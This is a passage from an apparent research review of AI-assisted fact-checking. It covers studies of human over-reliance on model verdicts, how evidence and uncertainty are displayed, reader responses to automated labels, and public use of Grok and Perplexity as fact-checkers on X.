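Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, got a more encouraging result with 208 members of the public. Participants assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. For each, they saw a model's verdict, a certainty score and two boxes that opened the evidence documents in the same window. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and half had a certainty score above 50%. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

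One group received the verdict and score with no further explanation. A second also received an explanation of the verdict, and a third an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. The uncertainty explanation showed, for example, where two documents disagreed.

| | No explanation | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
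| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The groups showed no statistically significant differences in how often they used the verdicts. Across all groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

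Easy access to evidence is probably the main reason these results differ from the earlier ones. In the experiments by Si and colleagues and Irons and colleagues, people who received only an explanation had nothing to compare it with. But access alone may not be enough. Crowdworkers who had both passages and an explanation got only 43% right when the model was wrong, compared with 54% for those who had only passages. With groups of 16, that gap could be chance, but the crowdworkers also had more to read, with ten passages averaging 188 words. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

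The explanations also differed. In the 2026 experiment by Warren and colleagues, they quoted specific parts of the evidence, so participants could see when a quotation didn't support the verdict. GPT-3.5's explanations were short, fluent arguments, and many of the people who resisted a wrong one did so because it contradicted itself. A persuasive explanation may also fail to describe how the model reached its verdict. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that such explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide a model's errors.

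The experiments also made different comparisons. Everyone in the study by Warren and colleagues saw a verdict, including the group without explanations. The study can therefore show that adding an explanation did little measurable harm, but not that the verdict itself was harmless. People who saw no explanation still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. Participants could also choose "do more research" without facing extra work, whereas a fact-checker who chose it would face perhaps two more hours.

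Jain and colleagues more directly tested the effect of showing a verdict. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, with different parts of an AI assistant's work visible to them. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised participants' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

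Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to about 86% when the assistant was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided participants when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Showing two opposing arguments, each with its own verdict, neither helped nor harmed. These studies suggest that evidence is the safest help to give a reviewer, and that explanations are less risky when they quote evidence the reviewer can open immediately.

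### Practice and loss of skill

A reviewer also needs enough skill to recognise a mistake, and regular use of AI may weaken that skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), an MIT Media Lab study, followed 67 people through three sessions, held at the start and after two and four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four pairs of headlines and images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new pairs without help.

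Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But when participants judged new pairs alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from failing to recognise fakes. Participants also agreed with the chatbot more often as the weeks passed. One described being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories.

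Both measurements behind the 15-point fall came after participants had used the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a fall from the level before the study. The test at the beginning of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, and scores on it fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. The larger fall may partly reflect tiredness or a short-lived habit of relying on the chatbot.

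The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so even the larger fall may have had another cause, such as boredom. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. The researchers had also removed the items their system got wrong, so the study measured what people learned from a chatbot that was usually right, not whether they would have resisted a wrong answer.

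The evidence that people failed to learn is stronger than the evidence that they lost skill. *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025) reports an earlier experiment by the same team with 80 people. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with the chatbot and returned to 60% on new items without it.

In the four-week study, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to recognise more fakes afterwards, although they did somewhat worse during the conversation. MIT News quotes Valdemar Danry, who led the study with Anku Rani, as calling this "a trade-off between speed and effort". The researchers tested many conversational strategies and this result is only a correlation, so a separate experiment is needed to test whether guiding questions help.

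Practising without a machine's answers seems to improve accuracy. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unaided participants' average accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one, after the pool of participants had gained experience. By then, showing participants the assistant's evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing its reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. A display may therefore make experienced fact-checkers less accurate even if it helps new ones.

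A newsroom can protect its staff's skills by having everyone do some checks entirely by hand. If it assigns these checks at random and has an editor score them, it will also notice any decline in skill. The same checks can serve as the manual comparison in a trial that measures how much labour the tool saves.

### Do these results apply to professionals?

Almost all the participants in these experiments were members of the public, and many were crowdworkers. Professional fact-checkers know more about sources, have a reputation to protect and are used to doubting what they read. Irons and colleagues expect that experienced professionals may be less inclined to accept a model's explanation. But fact-checkers also work to deadlines and may review the same software's verdicts for months, long enough to get used to the software being right.

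Professional fact-checkers are hard to study. When Warren and colleagues recruited for their 2025 interviews, they received more than 200 spurious responses and ended up with ten participants. The interviews show what fact-checkers want from software, but not how often they accept its mistakes.

In one of the few experiments with journalists, 24 American journalists role-played invented breaking news stories, deciding how to verify videos and whether to publish them (University of Mississippi, *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists*, 2024). They could use DeFake, a program that estimates whether someone has manipulated a recording. Most first tried familiar methods such as calling a source, and used DeFake when they ran short of time or met another obstacle. They were more thorough with videos that could have a large social or political impact. A few relied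 too much on the program, especially when it agreed with their first impression.

This suggests that professional habits offer some protection, though the sample is small and the program judged videos, not written claims. It also points to a risk that tests of wrong verdicts can miss. A journalist who already believes a video is fake may treat the program's agreement as confirmation and stop checking, even if the same poor lighting led both to the wrong verdict.

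Some evidence of skill loss among professionals comes from medicine. Rani and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who had used AI to detect cancer became worse at detecting it without AI. No comparable study of fact-checkers seems to exist.

### Judging before the verdict appears

The safeguard with the clearest logic is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the machine's. Suppose a reviewer who has read the evidence is right 80% of the time, the model is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. On true-or-false claims, they will

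- agree and be right on 68% of claims (0.80 × 0.85);
- agree and be wrong on 3% (0.20 × 0.15);
- disagree on the remaining 29%.

When the reviewer and the model agree, they are right about 96% of the time (68/71). The newsroom can give the disagreements to a second fact-checker, and if that person resolved them all correctly, 97% of the final verdicts would be right. This calculation doesn't hold if the reviewer sees the model's verdict first, because the reviewer may then have simply copied it. It is also too optimistic if the reviewer and the model read the same misleading documents, because their errors are then not independent.

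Experiments support the method only partly. *AI Watchdog* reports that when each decision stands alone, making people commit to a judgement first, or otherwise interrupting automatic acceptance, reduces over-reliance more reliably than explanations do. But the same paper cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such measures failed, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Liu and colleagues warn that these measures add mental effort and can lead people to reject good advice. Participants in the MIT study also judged every item before talking to the chatbot, but their unaided accuracy still declined.

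The main practical problem is time. If the reviewer has to complete a 120-minute check before seeing the model's verdict, the tool saves no time. A reasonable compromise is to have the reviewer read the evidence the software has collected, enter a provisional verdict with a one-sentence reason, and only then open the model's verdict. Reviewers can still do the full manual check on a random sample of claims and on those that could seriously harm someone.

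### Showing evidence and uncertainty

Putting the evidence first has better experimental support, from Si and colleagues, Irons and colleagues, and Jain and colleagues. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources, far fewer than opened the documents in their own experiment. A newsroom should therefore display the relevant passage beside the claim, with the rest of the document one click away.

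Evidence can also mislead, because the software selects what reviewers see. For example, a careful reviewer who saw only the statistics office's table would probably accept the employment minister's claim as true. Si and colleagues found that crowdworkers were less accurate when the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence. Reviewers should therefore run at least one search of their own for what the claim leaves out.

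The source's name should be visible too. Warren and colleagues hid it so that participants' existing opinions of a source would not affect the results. Some participants then tried to guess who had written the documents, and treated statistics as a sign of reliability.

The evidence for displaying uncertainty is mixed. Participants in that experiment used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty scores and 46.5% of those with low ones, so they paid attention to the scores. This helps only if a low score means that an error is more likely. Written explanations of uncertainty brought no significant improvement, and some people found them confusing. One example gave the verdict "false" with 31% certainty. If that were the probability that the claim was false, the claim would more likely be true, but the score was a different measure, based on how the model divided its probability between the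 two answers.

Confidence scores may be more useful for deciding which claims people should review. Jain and colleagues ran their model 50 times on each sentence and defined confidence as the share of valid answers that agreed with the most common one. The model alone was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. When a majority vote by people decided the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or less, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. Giving those people the assistant's evidence, but not its verdict, raised it to 91.3%.

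In the system Jain and colleagues tested, however, no person reviewed the other 1,638 sentences. The published accuracies imply that the model was wrong on about 125 of them, more than half of its errors. A newsroom using this method would be fully automating fact-checking wherever the model was confident, so it would also need to review a sample of those verdicts.

Another option is to show the model's two most likely answers instead of one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), this raised people's accuracy on difficult questions by 17.4 points where the model's preferred answer was right, and did not significantly reduce it where that answer was wrong. It is less obviously useful for true-or-false claims, because the two answers would always be "true" and "false". With more detailed labels, a choice between "true" and "mixed" could prompt the reviewer to look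 for missing context.

### Planting errors and auditing accepted verdicts

A newsroom usually doesn't know how many errors its reviewers miss, because nobody rechecks an accepted verdict unless a reader complains. It can estimate the number by planting errors in some drafts, as researchers do. An editor might change a figure, swap two countries or attach a source that doesn't support the verdict. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 70%. If they also caught 21 real errors in the same period, the drafts probably contained about 30 (21 / 0.70), so about nine got through.

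The accuracy of this estimate depends on how realistic the planted errors are. Irons and colleagues edited their wrong answers to match the format and level of detail of the right ones, so that participants couldn't recognise them at a glance. A newsroom should base its planted errors on mistakes its software has made, including correct figures with missing context. A small sample also makes the estimate uncertain. Catching 14 of 20 errors is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

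Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. People may stop checking when they believe errors are rare, as Lijo's AI reviewers did. No published study seems to have tested this in a newsroom. Staff should know that the newsroom plants errors, though not where, or they may reasonably feel their editor is trying to trap them. The publishing system must block every planted draft automatically, because a forgotten one would be published as a false verdict under the newsroom's name.

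Audits of accepted verdicts find types of error that were not among the planted ones. Each month, the newsroom draws a random sample of accepted verdicts, and a colleague repeats those checks without seeing the original verdicts. In the example at the start of this section, an audit of 100 accepted verdicts would find about 12 wrong ones if the reviewer caught 30% of errors, and about 5 if the reviewer caught 70%. A smaller sample of rejected verdicts would show how often reviewers reject correct ones.

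The newsroom can also audit more heavily where over-reliance is likely. Liu and colleagues found that people who let errors through tended to skip the instructions, copy whole sections at once and accept the chatbot's answer even after questioning it. People who caught errors read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted. In fact-checking software, accepting a verdict within seconds or without opening any evidence would be a similar warning sign. The newsroom should report these extra audits separately from the random sample, because combining them would make the overall error rate look worse than it is.

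An audit should record why each error got through. If the evidence on screen contradicted the verdict, the reviewer probably trusted the software too much, and showing the verdict later might help. If the evidence supported a wrong verdict, the reviewer needed a better search. If several reviewers accepted the same kind of error, such as a true statistic with a misleading starting date, the newsroom can plant more errors of that kind and see whether its staff learn to catch them.

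## How readers respond to automated verdicts

When a platform or chatbot publishes verdicts without review, no editor catches the mistakes that readers miss. The early experiments on how readers react to automated verdicts used a model that made many mistakes.

### An early test with ChatGPT

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 real political headlines. Half of the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. One group of participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. Within both groups, each participant saw the headlines alone, with a ChatGPT check under each one, with an optional ChatGPT check revealed by clicking a button, or with a check written by a person.

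ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5 and could not search the web. It recognised most false headlines but seldom confirmed true ones.

| | Judged true | Unsure | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 14 of the 20 true headlines and 6 of the 20 false ones has a discernment of 40 percentage points (70% − 30%). ChatGPT's checks did not significantly change discernment, which was 4.5 points lower among people who had to see the checks and 0.3 points lower among those who could choose whether to see them. The human-written checks raised it by 18.1 points.

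Belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when it was unsure about them. These were only four of the 20 true headlines and two of the 20 false ones, so they lowered average discernment by about 2.6 and 0.9 points, which together account for most of the 4.5-point difference. Correctly calling a headline false did not significantly reduce belief in it. The main benefit was that people were 11.1 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed. They were also 9.8 points more willing to share the false headlines that it was unsure about, though a result based on two headlines may not hold for others.

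The comparison with human-written checks is weak evidence of whether readers prefer people to machines. The researchers did not tell participants that a person had written these checks, which opened with a clear, correct verdict and stated whether the publisher was trustworthy. The researchers also added this group about a year after the others. The 18-point gain therefore shows what clear, correct checks can achieve, regardless of who writes them.

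Of the participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's checks, just over half opened nearly all of them, 37 out of 40 on average, and the rest opened seven or eight. Where ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people who opened the check were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. The checks probably did not cause this, because people who had to see the same checks showed no such increase. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that many participants had already made up their minds and wanted to confirm their view or catch the AI in a mistake. If a platform compared readers who click on a check with readers who don't, the result would therefore reflect differences between those readers more than the effect of the check.

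### Chatbots that search the web

Newer chatbots change people's minds more, for better and for worse. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested 705 Americans with live chatbots that used GPT-5.1 and searched the web. One version searched only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to express a left-leaning outlook, and the other did the same for the right. Both had to begin their answers with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite at least three sources, including a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible.

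Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot at least one question about each, and rated the headlines again. In one experiment, 412 people used each of the two chatbot versions for four headlines. In the other, 293 people chose one version and used it for all eight headlines. The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the version, the experiment and whether the headline was true.

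| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, people who used both versions | Average change in trust, people who chose one |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

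A wrong verdict on a true headline reduced trust about as much as a correct verdict increased it. A verdict that wrongly confirmed a false headline had a smaller effect, perhaps because some participants already had good reasons to doubt the story.

The chatbot's politics had surprisingly little effect on whether people changed their minds. Given the choice, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates picked the left-leaning version, and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one, but people also changed their minds after using a chatbot from the other side. The exception appeared only in the experiment where everyone used both versions. In that experiment, trust in true headlines that were politically distant from the participant rose less when the participant saw the chatbot as politically distant too.

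Partisan chatbots could still do harm. Both versions in the experiment had to consult fact-checking sites, which kept their verdicts mostly accurate. An operator could leave out that requirement, and readers might then follow the chatbot just as readily. The experiment also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some participants may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it.

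### Why the two studies disagree

He and colleagues suspect that three differences explain why their chatbots helped people and ChatGPT did not. ChatGPT was a general-purpose chatbot with no web search or special instructions for fact-checking. The headlines in the ChatGPT study varied widely in age, while He and colleagues used only headlines from the previous six months. Participants in the ChatGPT study saw screenshots of its answers, while He and colleagues let their participants ask a live chatbot as many questions as they liked.

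For true headlines, accuracy alone could explain most of the gap. ChatGPT confirmed 15% of them and called 20% false. If each verdict had changed trust by as much as it did among the people who used both of the newer chatbots, the average effect would have been

0.15 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.96 = −0.05

The gains and losses nearly cancel out, even before counting the 65% of true headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about.

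Belief in false headlines did not fall even though ChatGPT identified 90% of them, about as many as the newer chatbots did, so accuracy cannot explain the result. Human-written checks barely reduced belief in them either, since 15.6 points of their 18.1-point gain came from greater belief in true headlines. The experiment's design is therefore a more likely cause than anything peculiar to AI. For example, DeVerna and colleagues asked for a yes or no, which cannot show when a reader goes from trusting a story completely to trusting it a little.

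### When readers know which chatbot it is

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tested fact-checks by language models in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. The checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that a check came from Grok, the chatbot built into X, and not when they knew that it came from Perplexity, another chatbot that answers questions on X.

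He and colleagues found almost no such division, although their chatbots were openly partisan in tone. Reputation is a likely reason for the difference. Participants had never used these chatbots and had seen only a list of example news outlets for each, such as *The Guardian* or Fox News. Grok, by contrast, belongs to Elon Musk's company, and many Americans already have an opinion of Musk. On X, users who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity. A publisher that uses a well-known chatbot should expect readers' feelings about the chatbot's owner to affect how they receive its verdicts.

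### Wrong labels and missing labels

Labels can do harm even when most of them are right. A wrong warning can make people distrust accurate information, an effect that psychologists discovered while studying eyewitnesses and call the tainted truth effect. In a typical experiment, people watch or hear about an event, later read an accurate account of it and then take a memory test. Before the test, the researchers tell some of them that the account contained errors. These people then recognise fewer of the facts in it, because they reject accurate details along with the supposed errors. Echterhoff and colleagues named the effect in 2007, and later experiments found a milder version of it with political news.

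ChatGPT had the same effect when it called true headlines false, lowering belief in them by 12.75 points. This is harmful because readers already doubt too much. Pfänder and Altay's *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025), which combined many earlier experiments, found that people are better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. This bias was stronger when headlines came with a picture, as they usually do on social media.

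A platform that puts warnings on some false stories may also mislead readers into assuming that the stories without one have passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans recruited online. One group saw no warnings. For the other, six of the 12 false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. The tag made people rate those headlines as somewhat less accurate, but they rated the untagged false headlines as somewhat more accurate than the first group did.

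Pennycook and colleagues showed mathematically that even a perfectly rational reader would do this. Suppose a reader thinks that half of all such headlines are true, that fact-checkers have examined 40% of them, and that the fact-checkers make no mistakes. Out of 100 headlines, 50 are true and get no warning. Of the 50 false ones, 20 get a warning and 30 don't. That leaves 80 headlines without a warning, of which 50, or 63%, are true. In general, if *q* is the share of headlines that the reader expects to be true and *c* the share that the reader thinks someone has checked,

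probability that an unlabelled headline is true = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − c))

With *q* at 50%, the result rises from 53% when the reader thinks 10% of headlines have been checked to 91% when the reader thinks 90% have.

This reasoning is sound as long as the reader is right about *c*. Automation may make that less likely, because readers could assume that a platform that labels thousands of posts a day checks nearly everything. If they believe it covers 90% of headlines when it covers only 40%, they will give an unlabelled headline a 91% chance of being true when the real figure is 63%.

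The remedy is to label true stories as well. A missing label then shows only that nobody has checked the story, so the reader has no reason to move from 50%. In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Warnings on some false headlines again made people more willing to consider sharing unlabelled ones, but adding "TRUE" tags to some true headlines slightly reversed this effect.

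### Do readers treat machines as authorities?

Many researchers attribute people's trust in automated verdicts to the "machine heuristic", a tendency to assume that computers are objective and accurate. Readers' willingness to follow a machine's mistakes is weak evidence for this heuristic, because the eyewitness experiments show that they also follow mistaken warnings from people. The chatbots that He and colleagues tested also cited news outlets and fact-checking sites, so some participants may have trusted sources such as Snopes more than the software.

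Comparing AI labels with human ones is a better test, but the results conflict. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments in the United States and Britain during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles. AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and often gave more weight to the news source's reputation.

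American Republicans responded better to AI in a later experiment, reported in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (Hegemann, 2025). The 1,450 Republican participants used a simulated social media feed in which invented users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. AI labels reduced reactions, reposts and comments on false posts more than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. But the effects were small. Across all types of label, engagement with misleading posts fell by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%.

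Differences between the studies could reconcile the two findings. Hegemann tested only Republicans, and Democrats might have responded to AI labels even more strongly. She also measured engagement, and people may comment on a post without believing it. Attitudes may also have changed since the Colorado experiments, which took place before chatbots became an everyday tool. Hegemann mentions a 2020 experiment in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information.

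People's trust in AI also depends on how much they trust the alternatives. In a 2025 experiment by Horne, cited by He and colleagues, warnings attributed to AI worked better than warnings from other sources on people who distrusted news organisations. But human fact-checkers can also influence people who distrust them. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28%. Even among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the warnings reduced sharing by more than 16%. Glauser notes that researchers know far less about how the public views AI fact-checks.

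Other evidence suggests that people think less highly of AI than of humans. DeVerna and colleagues cite research on conversation, health messages and advertising in which people tended to judge a text more harshly once they knew AI had written it, and to prefer human work. In their own experiment, many participants opened ChatGPT's correct fact-checks of false headlines and still believed the headlines. People clearly pay attention to automated verdicts, but few of these results fit the idea that they defer to a verdict because it comes from a machine.

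Readers may be politer to a chatbot that corrects them than to a person, or at least less interested in arguing with it. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) found that personal attacks followed 72% of corrections that people made themselves and none of those they made by calling on Grok. Calling on Grok could therefore help users who want to correct a falsehood without inviting abuse. The finding does not show that the people corrected accepted Grok's answer, because they may have seen no point in insulting a chatbot.

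Readers' trust is a poor measure of how good a system is. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. The model could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. People whose chatbot argued for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those whose chatbot argued against it. A publisher that judged its fact-checking software by readers' ratings could therefore choose the less accurate system.

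### Showing a verdict

The simplest policy is to warn readers only about claims that the software judges false, but this is riskier than it looks because most news is true. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 headlines, of which 950 are true and 50 are false, and the software labels 90% of each kind correctly. It would label 45 false headlines and 95 true ones as "false", so about two thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

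The changes in trust that He and colleagues measured among people who used both chatbots give a rough idea of the consequences. In this table, a plus sign means trust moved in the right direction.

| Label | Headlines | Change in trust per headline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False" on a false headline | 45 | +0.78 | +35 |
| "False" on a true headline | 95 | −0.96 | −91 |
| "True" on a true headline | 855 | +0.93 | +795 |
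| "True" on a false headline | 5 | −0.45 | −2 |

Showing only the warnings would do more than twice as much harm as good. Warnings alone would do more good than harm only if the software mislabelled fewer than about 4% of true headlines. Labelling true headlines as well greatly changes the balance between good and harm, and avoids the implied truth effect.

The figure of 795 is certainly too high. Half of the headlines in the experiment were false, so participants had reason to be suspicious. Readers of an ordinary feed already trust most of the true stories they see, so a label has less trust to add. They would also soon ignore "true" labels if every weather report carried one. A platform could reserve these labels for true stories that many people doubt. It should set a high threshold for calling a claim false, and for calling one true where a mistake could hurt someone.

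The publisher also has to decide whether to name the model. Naming Grok may lead some readers to judge a check by their politics, but hiding the name would keep readers from knowing who is responsible for a mistake. A sensible compromise would be to put the evidence and its sources first and the model's name below them. Nobody seems to have tested whether this order reduces the partisan response.

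### Showing only the evidence

A publisher could show readers the documents without a verdict. This worked well for people who were reviewing claims as a task, but they had agreed to read the evidence. On social media, few people would open a link to a document. In the ChatGPT experiment, nearly half of the participants left most checks unopened, even though they were in a study and only had to click a button.

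Readers who do look for themselves may not need the verdict. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used an ordinary search. For everyone else, the evidence has to be short enough to read at a glance. Under the employment minister's claim, a platform could write: "Youth unemployment fell from 300,000 to 200,000. The starting figure is from the worst quarter of a recession, and 40,000 young people stopped looking for work." This note is more useful than the label "mixed" because it tells readers what is wrong with the claim, and it gives them less reason to care which chatbot produced it.

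### What to show when the system is unsure

Readers don't always interpret a chatbot's uncertainty as intended. When ChatGPT expressed uncertainty about a false headline, people believed the headline more. When the newer chatbots labelled a false headline "Unverifiable", people trusted the headline less, and in one of the two experiments the label also reduced trust in true headlines. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT's answers often began with "It is possible that", which sounds like a mild endorsement, while "Unverifiable" could suggest that the story has failed a test.

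Showing nothing avoids both problems only if readers know that an unlabelled claim hasn't been checked. A platform could tell them with a neutral label such as "Not checked yet". For the rumour about the port fire, it could add what the search found and when: "At 2.15 pm, the port authority had not commented." Readers would then know that the answer may change and where to look for it.

Cameron Martel, the marketing researcher who led the study of 14,000 Americans, suggested to Glauser that AI systems refer breaking news and other claims they can't easily verify to human fact-checkers. This would use people's time where the software is weakest, but it would only work if the platform had fact-checkers.

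Some verdicts will turn out to be wrong, and changing the label helps only the readers who see the post later. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the effect of a misleading conversation, so it is worth telling people who saw the original verdict that it was wrong. Platforms can do this because they know which accounts they showed it to.

Before using a label widely, a platform should test it by showing it to some of its readers at random. The test should include true stories as well as false ones, because a warning that made people doubt everything would look like a success if the platform measured only belief in the false ones.

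## How chatbots perform when the public uses them as fact-checkers

On X, anyone who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok answers publicly underneath. Perplexity's bot also takes such questions. This fully automated fact-checking happens on a scale that no newsroom has approached, and readers choose the claims, whereas researchers choose them in most experiments on automated verdicts.

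### Who asks, and how often

Renault and colleagues counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) takes this figure from the September 2026 version of the study, which revised a slightly higher count in earlier drafts.

The real number of fact-checking requests is probably much higher. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025, and classified 21.7% of a three-month sample of exchanges as fact-checking. At that rate, users asked for about 1.5 million fact-checks that week. About half of the posts were in English, so other languages explain only part of the difference from Renault and colleagues' count. Renault and colleagues probably also used a narrower definition of a request.

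Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages from the first three months after X introduced the feature in March 2025. English accounted for 48.9% of the questions, followed by Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic. In 17.8% of the exchanges, the user wanted Grok to verify something. Of the users in the sample, 76.8% appeared only once, but this may understate how often people ask Grok questions because a random sample misses most of a frequent user's questions.

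Few people see any one answer. The median reply in that sample had 44 views, and Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after two days. A wrong answer therefore misleads few people, but a popular false post can attract hundreds of answers.

People in both parties question posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats. Two companies' bots, one more popular with Republicans and the other with Democrats, also rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning accounts. Professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people did the same in earlier research. Because both bots show this pattern, a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain it.

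### How often the bots agree with fact-checkers

For the latest version of their study, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% agreement among the fact-checkers themselves.

It would be a mistake to conclude that Grok was wrong about 42% of the posts. When fact-checkers disagree, no verdict can match all of them. Suppose all three rated every post, and let *a* be the share of posts on which all three agreed, *b* the share on which two agreed, and *c* the share on which all three differed. When two agree, only one of the three possible pairs matches, so

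fact-checkers' agreement with one another = a + b/3

A chatbot that always chose the most popular verdict would match all three fact-checkers in the first case, two in the second and one in the third:

highest possible agreement for a chatbot = a + 2b/3 + c/3

If two fact-checkers agree 59.3% of the time on average, the highest agreement a system can reach with individual fact-checkers is between about 73% and 80%, depending on how often all three differed. A company could not truthfully advertise 90% agreement on posts like these.

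Similar agreement rates don't show that Grok is as good as a fact-checker either. The rates count all disagreements equally, though two professionals might differ over whether the employment minister's claim is "mixed" or "mostly true", while a chatbot might call an invented video real. A sample of 188 posts also leaves a margin of error of up to seven percentage points, and an earlier draft with 100 posts showed a wider gap between the bot and the professionals. A more useful test would score the chatbot on posts where all the fact-checkers agree, and count separately how often it calls a false claim true or a true one false.

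Comparing the two bots' verdicts gives a minimum error rate without a human judge. In the February 2026 draft, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one called the claim true and the other false. At least one of them must be wrong in each of those cases, so at least 6.8% of their combined verdicts were wrong. Errors that both bots made would raise that figure.

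### What people question and what they are told

Wack and Warren collected 47,899 questions to Grok from January and February 2026, a 10% random sample of those containing phrases such as "is this true". They excluded deleted posts and replies, which left 29,294 posts. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of these and called 51.4% of them true. Of all the posts it answered questions about, it called a fifth mixed and declined to judge only 2.1%.

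The 51.4% figure depends on Grok's own verdicts, so Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check a sample of 600 questions. Where Perplexity reached a verdict, it matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Both rates are well above the 52.6% agreement in the earlier comparison, partly because they leave out mixed verdicts and claims Perplexity couldn't settle. About a quarter of the questions seemed rhetorical, but excluding them raised the share judged true only to 53.2%.

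If roughly half of the claims people question are true, people need confirmations as much as corrections, but other systems seldom provide them. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts in a large collection from 39 professional organisations were "true". Community Notes can't show the public a note saying that a post is accurate. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts, but only other contributors could see them.

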